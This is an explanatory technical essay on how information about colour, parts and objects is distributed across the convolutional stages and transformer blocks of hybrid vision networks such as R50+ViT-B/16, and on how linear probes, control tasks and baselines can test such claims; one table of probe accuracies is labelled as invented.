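# Low-, mid- and high-level information in hybrid convolution-transformer vision networks: where it lies and how to test it

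## The parts of a hybrid network and the three levels of information

A hybrid vision network is a neural network for images that combines convolution, which mixes values from a small neighbourhood of the image, with self-attention, which can mix values from anywhere in it. Networks built on convolution alone dominated computer vision for most of the 2010s. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) then showed that the Vision Transformer (ViT), a network built almost entirely on self-attention, could match them if trained on enough images (about 300 million in the largest runs). The paper also tried hybrids, and many other hybrid designs have appeared since.

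People commonly describe these networks by depth, saying that early layers hold edges and colours, middle layers hold parts and shapes, and late layers hold objects and the relations between them. This description comes from purely convolutional networks, where "early" and "late" have fairly clear meanings. In a hybrid, "layer" can mean several quite different things, so it helps to know the parts before asking what each one holds.

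### Convolution, downsampling and skip connections

A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high enters the network as an array of 224 × 224 × 3 numbers. The third dimension is usually called channels, which here are red, green and blue.

A convolutional layer slides small grids of numbers, called filters, over the array. At each position it multiplies every number in the filter (a weight) by the image value underneath and adds up the products. For example, a 3 × 3 filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right gives 0 over an evenly lit patch and 3 over a patch with brightness 0 on the left and 1 on the right. It therefore gives a large output at vertical edges where the image goes from dark on the left to bright on the right. The weights are learned in training rather than being written by hand. A layer has many filters, and each produces its own grid of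 outputs, so the next array has one channel per filter. The outputs for a given image are the layer's activations. A simple non-linear step usually follows (the most common one turns negative numbers into zero), because without it a stack of convolutions would amount to one large linear filter.

If the filter moves two positions at a time instead of one, the output grid is half as wide and half as high, which is called downsampling. A stage is a run of layers that all work at one grid size. ResNet-50, one of the convolutional networks introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), has four stages, with grids 56, 28, 14 and 7 positions wide. As the grid shrinks, the number of channels, or values at each position, grows from 256 to 512, 1,024 and 2,048.

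ResNets are named after their residual connections, also called skip connections. A small group of layers computes a function F of its input x, and the network then adds the input back to give y = F(x) + x. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced these connections because their plain 34-layer network made more errors than their plain 18-layer one, both on held-out images (28.5% against 27.9%) and on the training images. This was odd, because the deeper network could in principle match the shallower one by copying its layers and having the extra layers pass their input through unchanged. With skip connections, the 34-layer network's error on held-out images fell to 25.0%.

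Skip connections can improve accuracy, but they also make it harder to assign roles to layers. A layer bypassed by a skip connection only has to compute a change to its input, because the skip path carries the input forward. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that with a pure identity skip, a signal can travel directly from one residual unit to any other. An edge that appears in the activations of the tenth unit may therefore have been computed by the second. Between stages, the arrays differ in size, so the skip path needs an adjustment, such as a learned projection.

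### Tokens, self-attention and the transformer block

The transformer part of a hybrid network works on a list of vectors called tokens, each representing one position in the image grid. Self-attention updates every token with a weighted average over all tokens, and it computes new weights for each image.

It does so in a few steps. Three learned matrices turn each token into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The score between token i and token j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of the key, stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. A function called softmax then turns each token's scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for token i is the average of all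 the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is the formula that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) made standard:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Saying that one token "attends to" another means only that the attention weight between them is large. A single attention computation is called a head. Networks run several heads in parallel, each with its own learned matrices, then concatenate their outputs and multiply the result by another learned matrix.

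*CoAtNet* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compares this formula with the one for depthwise convolution, which treats each channel separately. Both compute a weighted sum over positions. In convolution, the weight between positions i and j depends only on the offset between them and is the same for every image, whereas in self-attention it depends on what the two positions contain. Convolution also sums over a small neighbourhood, while full self-attention sums over the entire grid. The number of attention weights therefore grows with the square of the number of tokens, which is why hardly anyone applies full self-attention to raw pixels.

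A transformer block consists of a self-attention sublayer and a small feed-forward network, the MLP. The MLP takes each token separately, expands it, applies a non-linear function and shrinks it back, so no information passes between positions there. Both sublayers sit inside skip connections. If z is the array of tokens that enters a block, Dosovitskiy and colleagues write the block as

z′ = MSA(LN(z)) + z

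z″ = MLP(LN(z′)) + z′

where MSA is self-attention with several heads and LN is a normalisation that rescales each token. Nothing ever overwrites z. After twelve blocks the array equals the original tokens plus 24 additions, two per block. The name for this running sum is the residual stream.

### The example network

The running example is R50+ViT-B/16, a hybrid network that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained. The name stands for ResNet-50, the "Base" size of Vision Transformer, and a total downsampling of 16. The convolutional part is a modified ResNet-50. Dosovitskiy and colleagues removed the fourth stage and added the same number of layers to the third, which by the ResNet table takes that stage from six residual units to nine. Their "stage 3" is conv4_x in the ResNet paper, where the numbering also counts the opening convolution. The related network R50+ViT-B/32 keeps the usual four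 stages and ends on a 7 × 7 grid.

| Step | R50+ViT-B/16 | R50+ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 224 × 224 × 3 | 224 × 224 × 3 |
| Opening 7 × 7 convolution | 112 × 112 × 64 | 112 × 112 × 64 |
| Pooling (keeps the largest value in each small window) | 56 × 56 × 64 | 56 × 56 × 64 |
| Stage 1, 3 residual units | 56 × 56 × 256 | 56 × 56 × 256 |
| Stage 2, 4 residual units | 28 × 28 × 512 | 28 × 28 × 512 |
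| Stage 3, 9 or 6 residual units | 14 × 14 × 1,024 | 14 × 14 × 1,024 |
| Stage 4, 3 residual units | none | 7 × 7 × 2,048 |
| Flattening and projection to width 768 | 196 × 768 | 49 × 768 |
| Class token joins | 197 × 768 | 50 × 768 |
| After each of the 12 blocks | 197 × 768 | 50 × 768 |
| Class token alone, to the classifier | 768 | 768 |

To pass features from the convolutional part to the transformer, the network multiplies the 1,024 numbers at each of the 14 × 14 positions by a learned matrix to get 768 numbers, then arranges the results as a sequence of tokens. It adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position, because attention by itself does not account for where a token came from. In a pure ViT-B/16, leaving out these position vectors cut accuracy on a quick ImageNet test from about 64% to 61%.

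The class token is an extra vector that starts out the same for every image and belongs to no position in the image. It picks up information from the other tokens through attention over the twelve blocks, and the classifier then uses only this token. This design is a convention, since Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that averaging the image tokens worked about as well once they changed the learning rate.

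Each block has twelve heads with vectors of length 64, and an MLP that expands 768 numbers to 3,072. From these sizes, the MLP has about 4.7 million weights and the attention sublayer 2.4 million, so explaining a transformer by its attention alone leaves out most of each block's weights. Each head computes a 197 × 197 matrix of attention weights in the /16 network and a 50 × 50 matrix in the /32 network. The finer grid takes more compute. Pre-training took 274 exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ arithmetic operations each) for the /16 hybrid and 106 for the /32. Their ImageNet accuracies were 85.6% and 84.9% after fine-tuning on 384-pixel images. At that image size the /16 grid is 24 × 24, so some of the arrays differ in size from those in the table.

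The transformer part of this network has no stages. All twelve blocks work on an array of the same shape, so nothing in the architecture forces block 10 to be coarser or more abstract than block 2. In the /16 hybrid, the 196 image tokens together contain 150,528 numbers (196 × 768), exactly as many as the image (224 × 224 × 3). The smaller grid alone is therefore no reason to think that early detail is gone by the time attention starts, though training may discard it. The /32 hybrid has a quarter as many numbers at the same point.

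The pure ViT-B/16 is a convenient comparison for this hybrid. It cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which also gives 196 tokens of width 768, and passes them through the same twelve blocks. It makes each token from raw pixels with a single matrix multiplication, while the hybrid first passes the image through 49 convolutional layers.

### Other ways to combine the two operations

R50+ViT-B/16 is the simplest hybrid design, with all the convolution before any attention. *A survey of the Vision Transformers and their CNN-Transformer based Variants* (Khan, Rauf and colleagues, 2023) sorts hybrids into seven groups. Three further examples show how much the arrangement can vary.

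CoAtNet has five stages, S0 to S4. The first three are convolutional, and the last two consist of transformer blocks that work at 1/16 and 1/32 of the image's width. For a 224-pixel image, attention therefore runs on a 14 × 14 grid and then on a 7 × 7 one. Dai and colleagues also put something like a convolution inside the attention by adding to each score, before the softmax, a learned number that depends only on the offset between the two positions. They considered only layouts with convolutional stages before transformer stages, because they already believed that convolution suits the local patterns of early processing, so the order is a design choice rather than a finding about vision.

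MobileViT (Mehta and Rastegari, 2021) alternates convolution and attention. Its repeating unit starts with a 3 × 3 convolution that mixes each position with its neighbours. It then divides the grid into patches of 2 × 2 positions and runs transformer blocks across the patches, separately for each of the four places within a patch, so top-left positions exchange information only with other top-left positions, and likewise for the other three. Because the convolution has already mixed neighbouring positions, information can still travel between any two positions in the grid. The unit then folds the result back into a grid, joins it to its own input and fuses the two with another convolution. The network applies this unit to grids of 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8, with two, four and three transformer blocks respectively. Attention on the 32 × 32 grid therefore comes well before the last convolution,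 so MobileViT has no separate convolutional part.

*Conformer* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2021) runs a convolutional branch and a transformer branch side by side after some shared initial layers. The convolutional branch shrinks from 56 × 56 to 7 × 7, while the transformer branch keeps 197 tokens throughout. From the second block on, a connecting unit resizes each branch's activations and adds them to the other's. Each branch has its own classifier, and the network sums the two outputs. Halfway through the network, there are therefore two arrays to examine, each already containing information from the other.

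### Low-, mid- and high-level information

Picture a photograph of a black-and-white dog carrying a yellow ball across a lawn, with a wooden fence behind.

Low-level information is the colour, brightness, contrast, edge orientation and fine texture of small areas of the image. In the photograph, it includes the yellow of the ball, the slant of the border between black and white fur at one point on the dog's flank, and the thin green streaks in the grass.

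Mid-level information groups low-level features into contours, surfaces and object parts. The ball's edge fragments form a closed round contour. The green streaks form one surface that continues behind the dog's legs. The ear, muzzle and paw are object parts, each with a local shape.

High-level information describes the objects in an image, the kind of scene, and how the objects relate to each other. In the photograph, the objects include a dog and a ball, and the scene is a garden. The dog is holding the ball and standing in front of the fence, and these are two relations that a list of objects would not contain.

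These definitions refer to the image rather than to layers because, if "low-level" meant "whatever the early layers hold", the claim that early layers hold low-level information would be true of any network. The borders between the levels are conventions, so a dog's eye could count as a part or as a small object. The levels are also correlated in practice. For example, a yellow, round region in a garden photograph is decent evidence for "ball", and green streaks are decent evidence for "garden".

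The distinction between local and global is different from the one between low-level and high-level, though the two are often confused. Designers of hybrids tend to talk about local features from convolution and global representations from attention, which is easy to misread as low-level and high-level. A dog far off in a field may fit inside a single 16-pixel square, so its category is high-level information about a very small area. The contour of a fence that runs across the whole picture is mid-level information. Peng and colleagues count contours and shape descriptors as global representations, along with the arrangement of objects over long distances, so their term covers two of the three levels. An attention head that reaches across the whole image is global in this sense, but its reach doesn't show what level of information it carries.

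### Where the idea of a hierarchy came from

The idea that vision builds up from edges to objects is older than deep learning. Around 1960, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to a bar or edge at a particular angle and place, while others tolerated shifts in its position. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that the second kind pool the outputs of the first. Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980, a forerunner of convolutional networks, copied this arrangement with alternating layers of the two kinds of cell.

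The idea got its present layer-by-layer form from a set of pictures in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). Zeiler and Fergus trained an eight-layer network, five of its layers convolutional, on 1.3 million labelled photographs. They then picked one strong activation, set every other activation in that layer to zero, and passed the result down through reversed versions of the pooling and filtering steps to produce an image in pixels. This image shows the structure in the photograph that caused the activation. They did this for the nine strongest activations of each channel in a random sample of channels.

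In layer 2, the pictures showed corners and combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 showed textures, such as mesh patterns, and printed text. Layer 4 showed more class-specific features, such as dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 showed entire objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs. Two years later, He and colleagues opened the ResNet paper by saying that deep networks "naturally integrate low/mid/high-level features", citing Zeiler and Fergus without further argument.

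The pictures show a striking progression, but they are weak evidence for a general law, partly because the network they come from had no attention. A channel's nine strongest activations also reveal little about how it behaves on the thousands of images where it responds weakly. Someone then has to decide what the nine pictures have in common. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review of the field, calls this subjectivity a major limitation of such methods, since the people interpreting the pictures are usually the method's inventors. Zeiler and Fergus point out a channel in layer 5, which is supposed to respond to entire objects, whose top nine photographs seem to share nothing until the reconstructions show that it responded to the grass in the background.

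## Turning a claim about a layer into a test

People sometimes design a network around claims about what its layers hold. In *LSA-PAST*, Stein, Mahyari and colleagues (2026) wanted a network to learn state-object pairs, such as "leather shoe", over a series of tasks without forgetting earlier pairs. They took a trained ViT-B/16 (the pure transformer from the previous section), froze its weights and trained only adapters, small matrices added to the attention sublayers. In their account, early layers ("e.g., 1-4") extract colour, texture and simple edges, middle layers ("e.g., 5-8") assemble these into object structure, and late layers relate objects across the whole image. They therefore put the adapters for states in the early layers, those for objects in the middle layers and those for whole pairs in the late layers.

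It is hard to say what result would contradict this account. If colour were as easy to read from layer 10 as from layer 2, the account might survive, since the early layers could still be the ones that compute colour. If layer 2 held shape as well as colour, whether this contradicted the account would depend on what Stein and colleagues mean when they write that early layers "primarily" extract colour and texture. They could be comparing these properties with others in the same layer, or comparing early layers with late ones.

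The layer roles come from four earlier papers. In one of them, *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled single neurons in four Vision Transformers of 12 blocks each. For each of the 768 outputs of a block's MLP, an automatic method used the images that activated it most to pick the best-fitting word from 20,000 common English words. Dorszewski and colleagues kept the roughly 310 to 330 neurons per layer whose words fitted better than that layer's average, and sorted the words into categories. Colour words were the largest category in the first layer and had almost vanished by the last. Textures appeared mainly in early and middle layers, while objects, plants and animals dominated the late layers.

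This is decent evidence for a gradual shift in what the clearly labelled neurons respond to, but it gives no reason to place a boundary after layer 4 or layer 8. None of the categories covers shapes, object parts or relations, so the study has little bearing on whether the middle layers represent shape or the late layers represent relations. It also doesn't show that the late layers no longer carry colour information, because that information could be spread thinly over neurons that have no clear label.

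Stein and colleagues also compared their depth-specific adapters with identical adapters in every layer, using the same number of trainable weights. The identical adapters were "competitive", but the depth-specific ones did consistently better. This supports their placement for their task. It is weaker evidence about where colour information lies, because an adapter in layer 2 changes the input to every later layer and could be helping with processing in those layers. They also call the hierarchy "approximate".

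### Four meanings of "this layer holds X"

The phrase has at least four meanings, and each calls for a different measurement.

X may be decodable from the layer, which means that a simple classifier trained on the layer's activations can predict X for new images. The word "simple" is needed because the activations are a function of the pixels, so the pixels already contain any information about the image that the activations do. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, give the example of an encrypted image. Encryption destroys nothing, since the key restores the picture, but a classifier would struggle with the encrypted version. They therefore measure information relative to a family of decoders, in their case linear ones:

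I(layer → X) = H(X) − H(X | layer)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X that remains when the best decoder in the family has no input, and H(X | layer) is the uncertainty that remains when it is given the layer's activations. Uncertainty is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the decoder assigns to the right answer. If X has two equally common values, H(X) is 1 bit. If the best decoder always assigns the right answer a probability of 0.9 when given the activations, H(X | layer) is about 0.15 bits, so the layer provides about 0.85 bits of information about X.

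X may be dominant in the layer, which means that differences in X account for much of how the activations vary from image to image. The prediction now runs the other way, from X to the activations. If a is the activation vector for an image, minus the average over all images, and â is the best linear prediction of a from X, the share of variance that X explains is

R² = 1 − mean‖a − â‖² / mean‖a‖²

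X may be first computed in the layer, meaning it was not decodable at any earlier point. This is very different from being decodable in the layer, because skip connections can carry X forward from earlier layers. Fel and colleagues extracted 10,000 features from the end of a ResNet-50 and took the 100 simplest and the 100 most complex. At each residual unit, they compared the features' final values with the activations on the skip path and on the main path. After the third unit, the skip path already carried nearly all the information about the simple features, and later units just passed it along. Both paths built up the complex features gradually, so it may be wrong to look for a single layer that computes them.

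The claim may be that the network uses X in the layer, meaning that changing X in the activations there changes the output to match. Testing this requires an intervention, and a negative result is hard to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the statistics used in interpretability research, describes cases where researchers removed a component and the output stayed the same because redundant pathways compensated. It also objects to reporting that a concept is linearly decodable as if this showed that the network computes it.

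### A case where the meanings come apart

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. The network had an easy task, copying one of the inputs, and a hard task, telling whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. After training, it got both right on every held-out list.

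Both answers can be decoded from the last layer before the output, since the output is itself a linear classifier on that layer. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, report that the easy answer explains over 50% of the variance there and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the two directions with the most variance shows two clusters, split by the easy answer, and almost no sign of the hard one. The network still uses both. When the researchers shifted the activations along the direction that separates odd from even, the hard answer flipped but the easy one did not, unless the shift was extremely large. Shifting along the easy direction flipped only the easy answer. It would be misleading to say that any layer first computes the easy answer, because it is one of the inputs. A linear classifier could decode it with at least 98% accuracy from the same layer of an untrained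 network.

The 2024 experiments found something similar with images, using convolutional networks trained to report an object's colour, texture and shape. Colour dominated the final pooling layer in networks without skip connections, while shape dominated it in ResNets, even though both kinds of network learned colour fastest. When the images contained three objects and the networks also had to report whether properties of two of them matched, colour and texture accounted for more variance than shape in both kinds. A picture of how a late layer arranges images could therefore suggest that late layers hold shape, or that they hold colour, when the networks can report both.

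Lampinen and colleagues require two things before saying that a layer represents X: X can be decoded from the layer, and interventions on X change behaviour as expected. That's a sensible standard, but it doesn't test whether X dominates the layer or is first computed there, so each of those claims still needs its own test.

### Choosing labels for each level

Stein and colleagues treat states as low-level cues such as colour and texture, but the states in their datasets include "parked" and "small". Whether a car is parked depends on its surroundings, so "parked" is high-level information by the definitions in the previous section. Dorszewski and colleagues sorted about 1,450 words into categories using two chatbots and their own judgement, and acknowledge that the choice of categories was subjective.

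The difficulty of extracting a property is a poor guide to its level. When Fel and colleagues ranked features by how late in the ResNet they became decodable, text watermarks were among the simple features, while curves were among the complex ones, along with ears and insect legs. A test that used curves as its low-level label would therefore seem to show that low-level information appears late.

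For R50+ViT-B/16, reasonable low-level properties are the average colour and main edge orientation of each 16×16-pixel square. Mid-level properties could be the object part that covers the square and the local shape of its outline. High-level properties could be the object's category and the relation between two objects. These properties should vary independently, which usually means rendering images in which yellow objects are balls no more often than cubes. Otherwise a classifier for "ball" can succeed by detecting yellow. The properties should also have the same number of possible values, since Lampinen, Chan and Hermann found that properties with more values tend to account for more variance near the output.

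### Choosing where to record

In the convolutional part, the natural recording points are after the opening convolution, after each stage, and just before and just after the projection to tokens. Comparing the last two also checks the probes. The projection is only a matrix multiplication, so any linear classifier on its outputs is equivalent to some linear classifier on its inputs. As long as the second recording comes before the position vectors are added, nothing can become more linearly decodable between the two points, and any jump in a probe's score comes from how the probe was fitted.

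Each transformer block offers many more places to record from. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) recorded eight per block: the outputs of both normalisations, the attention sublayer, the MLP's first matrix, its non-linear step and its second matrix, and the residual stream after each of the two skip additions. The example network has twelve blocks, so it has 96 such places.

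They trained nearly 90,000 linear probes on 15 pure vision transformers and 18 datasets. The best place to probe was the output of the MLP's non-linear step for 64.8% of the 270 pairs of model and dataset, and the residual stream at the end of a block for only 5.9%. Some of this advantage may come from size, because the inside of an MLP is usually wider than the residual stream. Either way, "layer 6" is too vague as a recording point. The best depth also depends on the test images. When Odonnat and colleagues fitted probes on clean images and tested them on corrupted ones, the best depth shifted to earlier layers as the corruption got worse.

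Activations recorded after the skip addition show what information is available at that depth, while the sublayer's output, recorded before the addition, shows what the sublayer contributes. That output can mislead by itself. For example, an MLP can only add to the residual stream, so to remove colour it has to output colour with the opposite sign. A probe on that output would decode colour perfectly, and only comparing the stream before and after the addition would show that colour had been removed.

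### Tokens, pooling and size

The class token starts out the same for every image, so a probe on it begins at chance for every property. If its curve for colour rises over the first few blocks, that shows only that the class token is picking up colour from the image tokens, which may have contained it from the start. The convolutional part has no class token, so comparisons across the boundary have to use the image tokens. However, the classifier reads only the class token, so nothing that block 12 adds to the image tokens can affect the output. The object's category might be perfectly decodable from the image tokens after block 12 even though the network makes no use of them there.

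Odonnat and colleagues average the image tokens into one vector. This suits a label for the whole image, such as its category, but a label for one square needs a probe on that square's token. Averaging also discards the arrangement of the tokens, except where the tokens themselves encode it, so relations are harder to read out. Joining all the positions end to end keeps the arrangement but produces very long vectors (802,816 numbers per image after stage 1), and a linear probe with that many inputs can easily memorise its training images. A small attention layer can instead learn how to pool the tokens. This tends to raise accuracy, but the readout is then no longer linear, and some of the accuracy may come from the probe rather than the layer being tested.

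To compare recording points fairly, one can average the earlier grids down to 14 × 14, so that each position stands for the same 16-pixel square. Random matrices can then bring all the vectors to the same number of dimensions. Keeping the directions with the most variance is more common, but it would have discarded the hard answer in the example with the odd and even sums.

Odonnat and colleagues give depth as a percentage of the blocks, which works for a pure transformer. In the hybrid, the percentage depends on what is counted. The convolutional part ends at 57% if each residual unit and each transformer block counts as one step, and at 67% if each convolutional layer and each transformer sublayer does. By either count, transformer blocks 1–4, which are early in a pure ViT, fall in the second half of the network. It is therefore safer to label the depth axis with the names of the recording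 points.

### Baselines

The first baseline applies the same pooling and probe to the image itself. The average colour of a square is the average of its pixels, so the probe scores perfectly on the raw image. Since no layer has to extract this information, probing the layers only tests how far into the network it is kept.

The second comparison is with an untrained copy of the network. Random filters still mix neighbouring pixels, and some will respond to edges by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a language network whose weights were all random. A simple probe on its activations still predicted, with some success, whether film reviews were positive or negative. Testing against random networks removed some false findings and made others much smaller. The paper also suggests randomising a single block, or using checkpoints from partway through training. For a hybrid,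 I would add a version with the trained convolutions and twelve random transformer blocks. If category is as easy to decode at the end of that network as at the end of the fully trained one, the learned attention has not made it easier to decode.

Results also vary between training runs, so a curve needs an error band computed from several runs. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann averaged over 10 to 128 runs, depending on the experiment. That is hardly practical for a hybrid that takes as much compute to pre-train as R50+ViT-B/16, and a result from one public set of weights may not hold for another training run. Training a smaller hybrid several times at least gives an idea of the spread.

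The reported score must come from images that were used neither to train the probe nor to choose the recording point. With 96 recording points and a 5% significance threshold, about five will look significant on average even if there is nothing to find. Probes also need control tasks, which check how well they can learn arbitrary labels.

### A test plan for the example network

The table applies the layer roles from *LSA-PAST* to the twelve blocks of R50+ViT-B/16 and adds a claim about the convolutional stages. Stein and colleagues made no claim about hybrids, so refuting the table's claims would not count against their account of the pure ViT.

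| Claim | Measurement | Predicted curve over depth | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour is decodable mainly in blocks 1–4 | Linear probe for the colour of each square, on the image tokens after every block | High up to block 4, then falling | Colour is as decodable after block 10 as after block 2 |
| Colour is dominant in blocks 1–4 | Share of variance that colour, shape and category each explain at the same points | Colour highest up to block 4, then overtaken | Another property is highest in blocks 1–4, or colour is highest throughout |
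| The convolutional stages first compute texture | Linear probe for the texture of each square, from raw pixels to block 12 | Rising through stages 1–3, then flat | The score rises more in the blocks than in the stages |
| Blocks 5–8 first compute object parts | Linear probe for the part that covers each square, from stage 1 to block 12, then again with blocks 5–8 randomised | Steepest rise in blocks 5–8 | Most of the rise comes earlier, or the random blocks do equally well |
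| The network uses relations in blocks 9–12 | Replace what one block adds with what it adds for an image that differs only in the relation, and count changed answers | Few changes up to block 8, many after | Blocks 1–8 cause as many changes, or a substitute image with the same relation does |

Terms like "falling" need a numerical definition before anyone looks at the results. In the first row, "falling" could mean a drop of at least 10 percentage points between block 2 and block 10 in each of five training runs. The first two rows can also give different results, since colour might dominate only the early blocks but remain decodable through the last block.

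The last row needs a network that answers questions about relations. R50+ViT-B/16 classifies images, so it would need a new output and some further training, which could move information from one block to another. If replacing one block's addition at a time never changed many answers, the claim would remain undecided, because several blocks might carry the same relation and the remaining ones could still supply it. The next test would be to replace the additions of blocks 9–12 together.

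## Reading properties out of a layer: probes, feature labels and reconstruction

Three of the five tests in that plan use a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the activations of a frozen network. Odonnat and colleagues credit Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio with introducing probes as a diagnostic tool. In convolutional classifiers, Alain and Bengio found that probe accuracy rose with depth. Other methods label a layer's units by what activates them, or try to reconstruct the image from the layer's activations. These methods all measure what information a layer makes available, but they don't show that the network uses it.

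### Training a probe at each recording point

For one property, the procedure has five steps.

1. Run labelled images through the frozen network and save the activation vector a at the recording point, either one per image or one per square.
2. Rescale each number in the vector to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the training images.
3. Fit a weight matrix W and a vector b so that softmax(Wa + b) gives a high probability to the correct label.
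4. Measure accuracy on images that played no part in the fitting.
5. Repeat with the same images at every other recording point, and plot accuracy against depth.

Step 3 minimises the loss

L = −(1/N) Σ log pₙ + λ‖W‖²

where N is the number of training examples and pₙ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of example n. A correct label with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, while one with probability 0.1 adds 2.30. The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its examples.

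Suppose someone probes R50+ViT-B/16 for three properties of rendered images, each with eight equally common values, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The accuracies below are invented.

| Recording point (invented numbers) | Edge orientation | Object part | Object category |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 94% | 31% | 18% |
| After stage 3 | 86% | 63% | 47% |
| After block 4 | 81% | 74% | 62% |
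| After block 8 | 72% | 79% | 80% |
| After block 12 | 58% | 66% | 91% |

The peaks follow the familiar hierarchy, with edges early, parts in the middle and categories at the end. Edge orientation is still far above chance after block 12, however, so the late blocks have not lost it. Parts peak after block 8, but two thirds of the rise (32 of 48 points) happens between stage 1 and stage 3, which is evidence against the claim that the middle blocks first compute parts.

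Scores are easier to compare within a column than within a row. After block 8, the scores are 80% for category and 79% for part, but the block may not hold the two equally well, because the eight categories might just be easier to tell apart than the eight parts.

The shape of a curve also depends on how well the probe's images match the network's training. Odonnat and colleagues probed a ViT-B on several datasets, then trained the whole network further on each one and probed it again. Before the extra training, the last block did well on photographs of flowers, but middle blocks did better on small photographs with heavy noise. Afterwards, accuracy rose up to the last block. A drop in accuracy in the late blocks may therefore mean only that the network learned a different task from the one the probe measures.

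### Which part of a transformer block to read

Odonnat and colleagues compared places within a block and found that the output of the MLP's non-linear step was usually the best to read. The normalisation just before the MLP came second, but was best for only 9.3% of the pairs of model and dataset. The choice of place often mattered more than the choice of block. Reading the residual stream at the best block recovered 31.9% of the possible improvement over reading it at the very end. Reading the non-linear step in the last block recovered 41.9%, and reading that step in the best block recovered 78.1%.

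The improvements are modest in percentage points. For the supervised ViT with 307 million parameters, average accuracy was 66.0% at the end of the last block, 68.3% at that block's non-linear step and 70.4% at the best place for each dataset. The last figure is somewhat inflated because the best place was chosen using the test images, as Odonnat and colleagues point out.

The extra width inside the MLP doesn't by itself explain why the non-linear step did so well. The output of the MLP's first matrix is just as wide, but it was the best place in at most 9.3% of pairs, since a higher share would have ranked it second. That matrix is a linear step, so it adds nothing a linear probe couldn't compute itself, while the non-linear step does. But even a random matrix followed by a non-linear step often helps a linear classifier, so a useful control would pass the same tokens through a random matrix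 of the same size and the same non-linear step. If the probe did equally well there, the MLP's learned weights would not explain the result.

Most of the 18 datasets test categories, but one contains photographs of 47 kinds of texture. At the end of the last block of the same supervised ViT, the probe classified texture with 72.6% accuracy, and probing at the best point in the network added only 2.6 points. In three other families of vision transformer, the gain was between 0.6 and 1.5 points. Texture was therefore almost as easy to read at the end as anywhere else. Some labels, such as "cobwebbed", are associated with particular objects, so object information may have helped. The study did not include hybrids, where the best point to probe could be different.

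### When the probe learns the task itself

A flexible probe can score well by memorising which activations go with which labels. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained the same probes on labels that mean nothing. They worked with ELMo, a language model, and the real task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. In the control task, every distinct word received a random tag and kept it wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always count as a verb. Grammar is no help here. The probe has to recognise the word and remember its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

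selectivity = task accuracy − control accuracy

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units is nearly as accurate at memorising random labels. Its 0.1-point advantage over the linear probe is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech non-linearly. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the probe's inputs and units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains that low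 selectivity leaves open where the probe's accuracy came from. A low score does not show that the layer lacks the property.

Hewitt and Liang also compared two layers of ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, and that this helps with both tasks.

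Images have no equivalent of a distinct word, so a vision control must attach random labels to some other unit. For example, the 16×16-pixel squares could be sorted into 1,000 groups with similar pixels, and each group given one of eight random labels. A control can also be based on position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes two such controls for a language model. In one, every position in a sequence gets a fixed random label, so a probe can succeed only by decoding a state's position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that only position can still predict the label. Both would carry over to image tokens. Sky is usually at the top of a photograph and grass at the bottom, so a probe for "grass" could do fairly well from position alone.

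*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes a good objection to control tasks. A word always has the same tag in a control task, whereas in the real task "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The control task therefore rewards pure memorising and doesn't resemble the real one. The same problem arises with groups of similar squares, because a plain yellow square may belong to a ball in one image and a wall in another.

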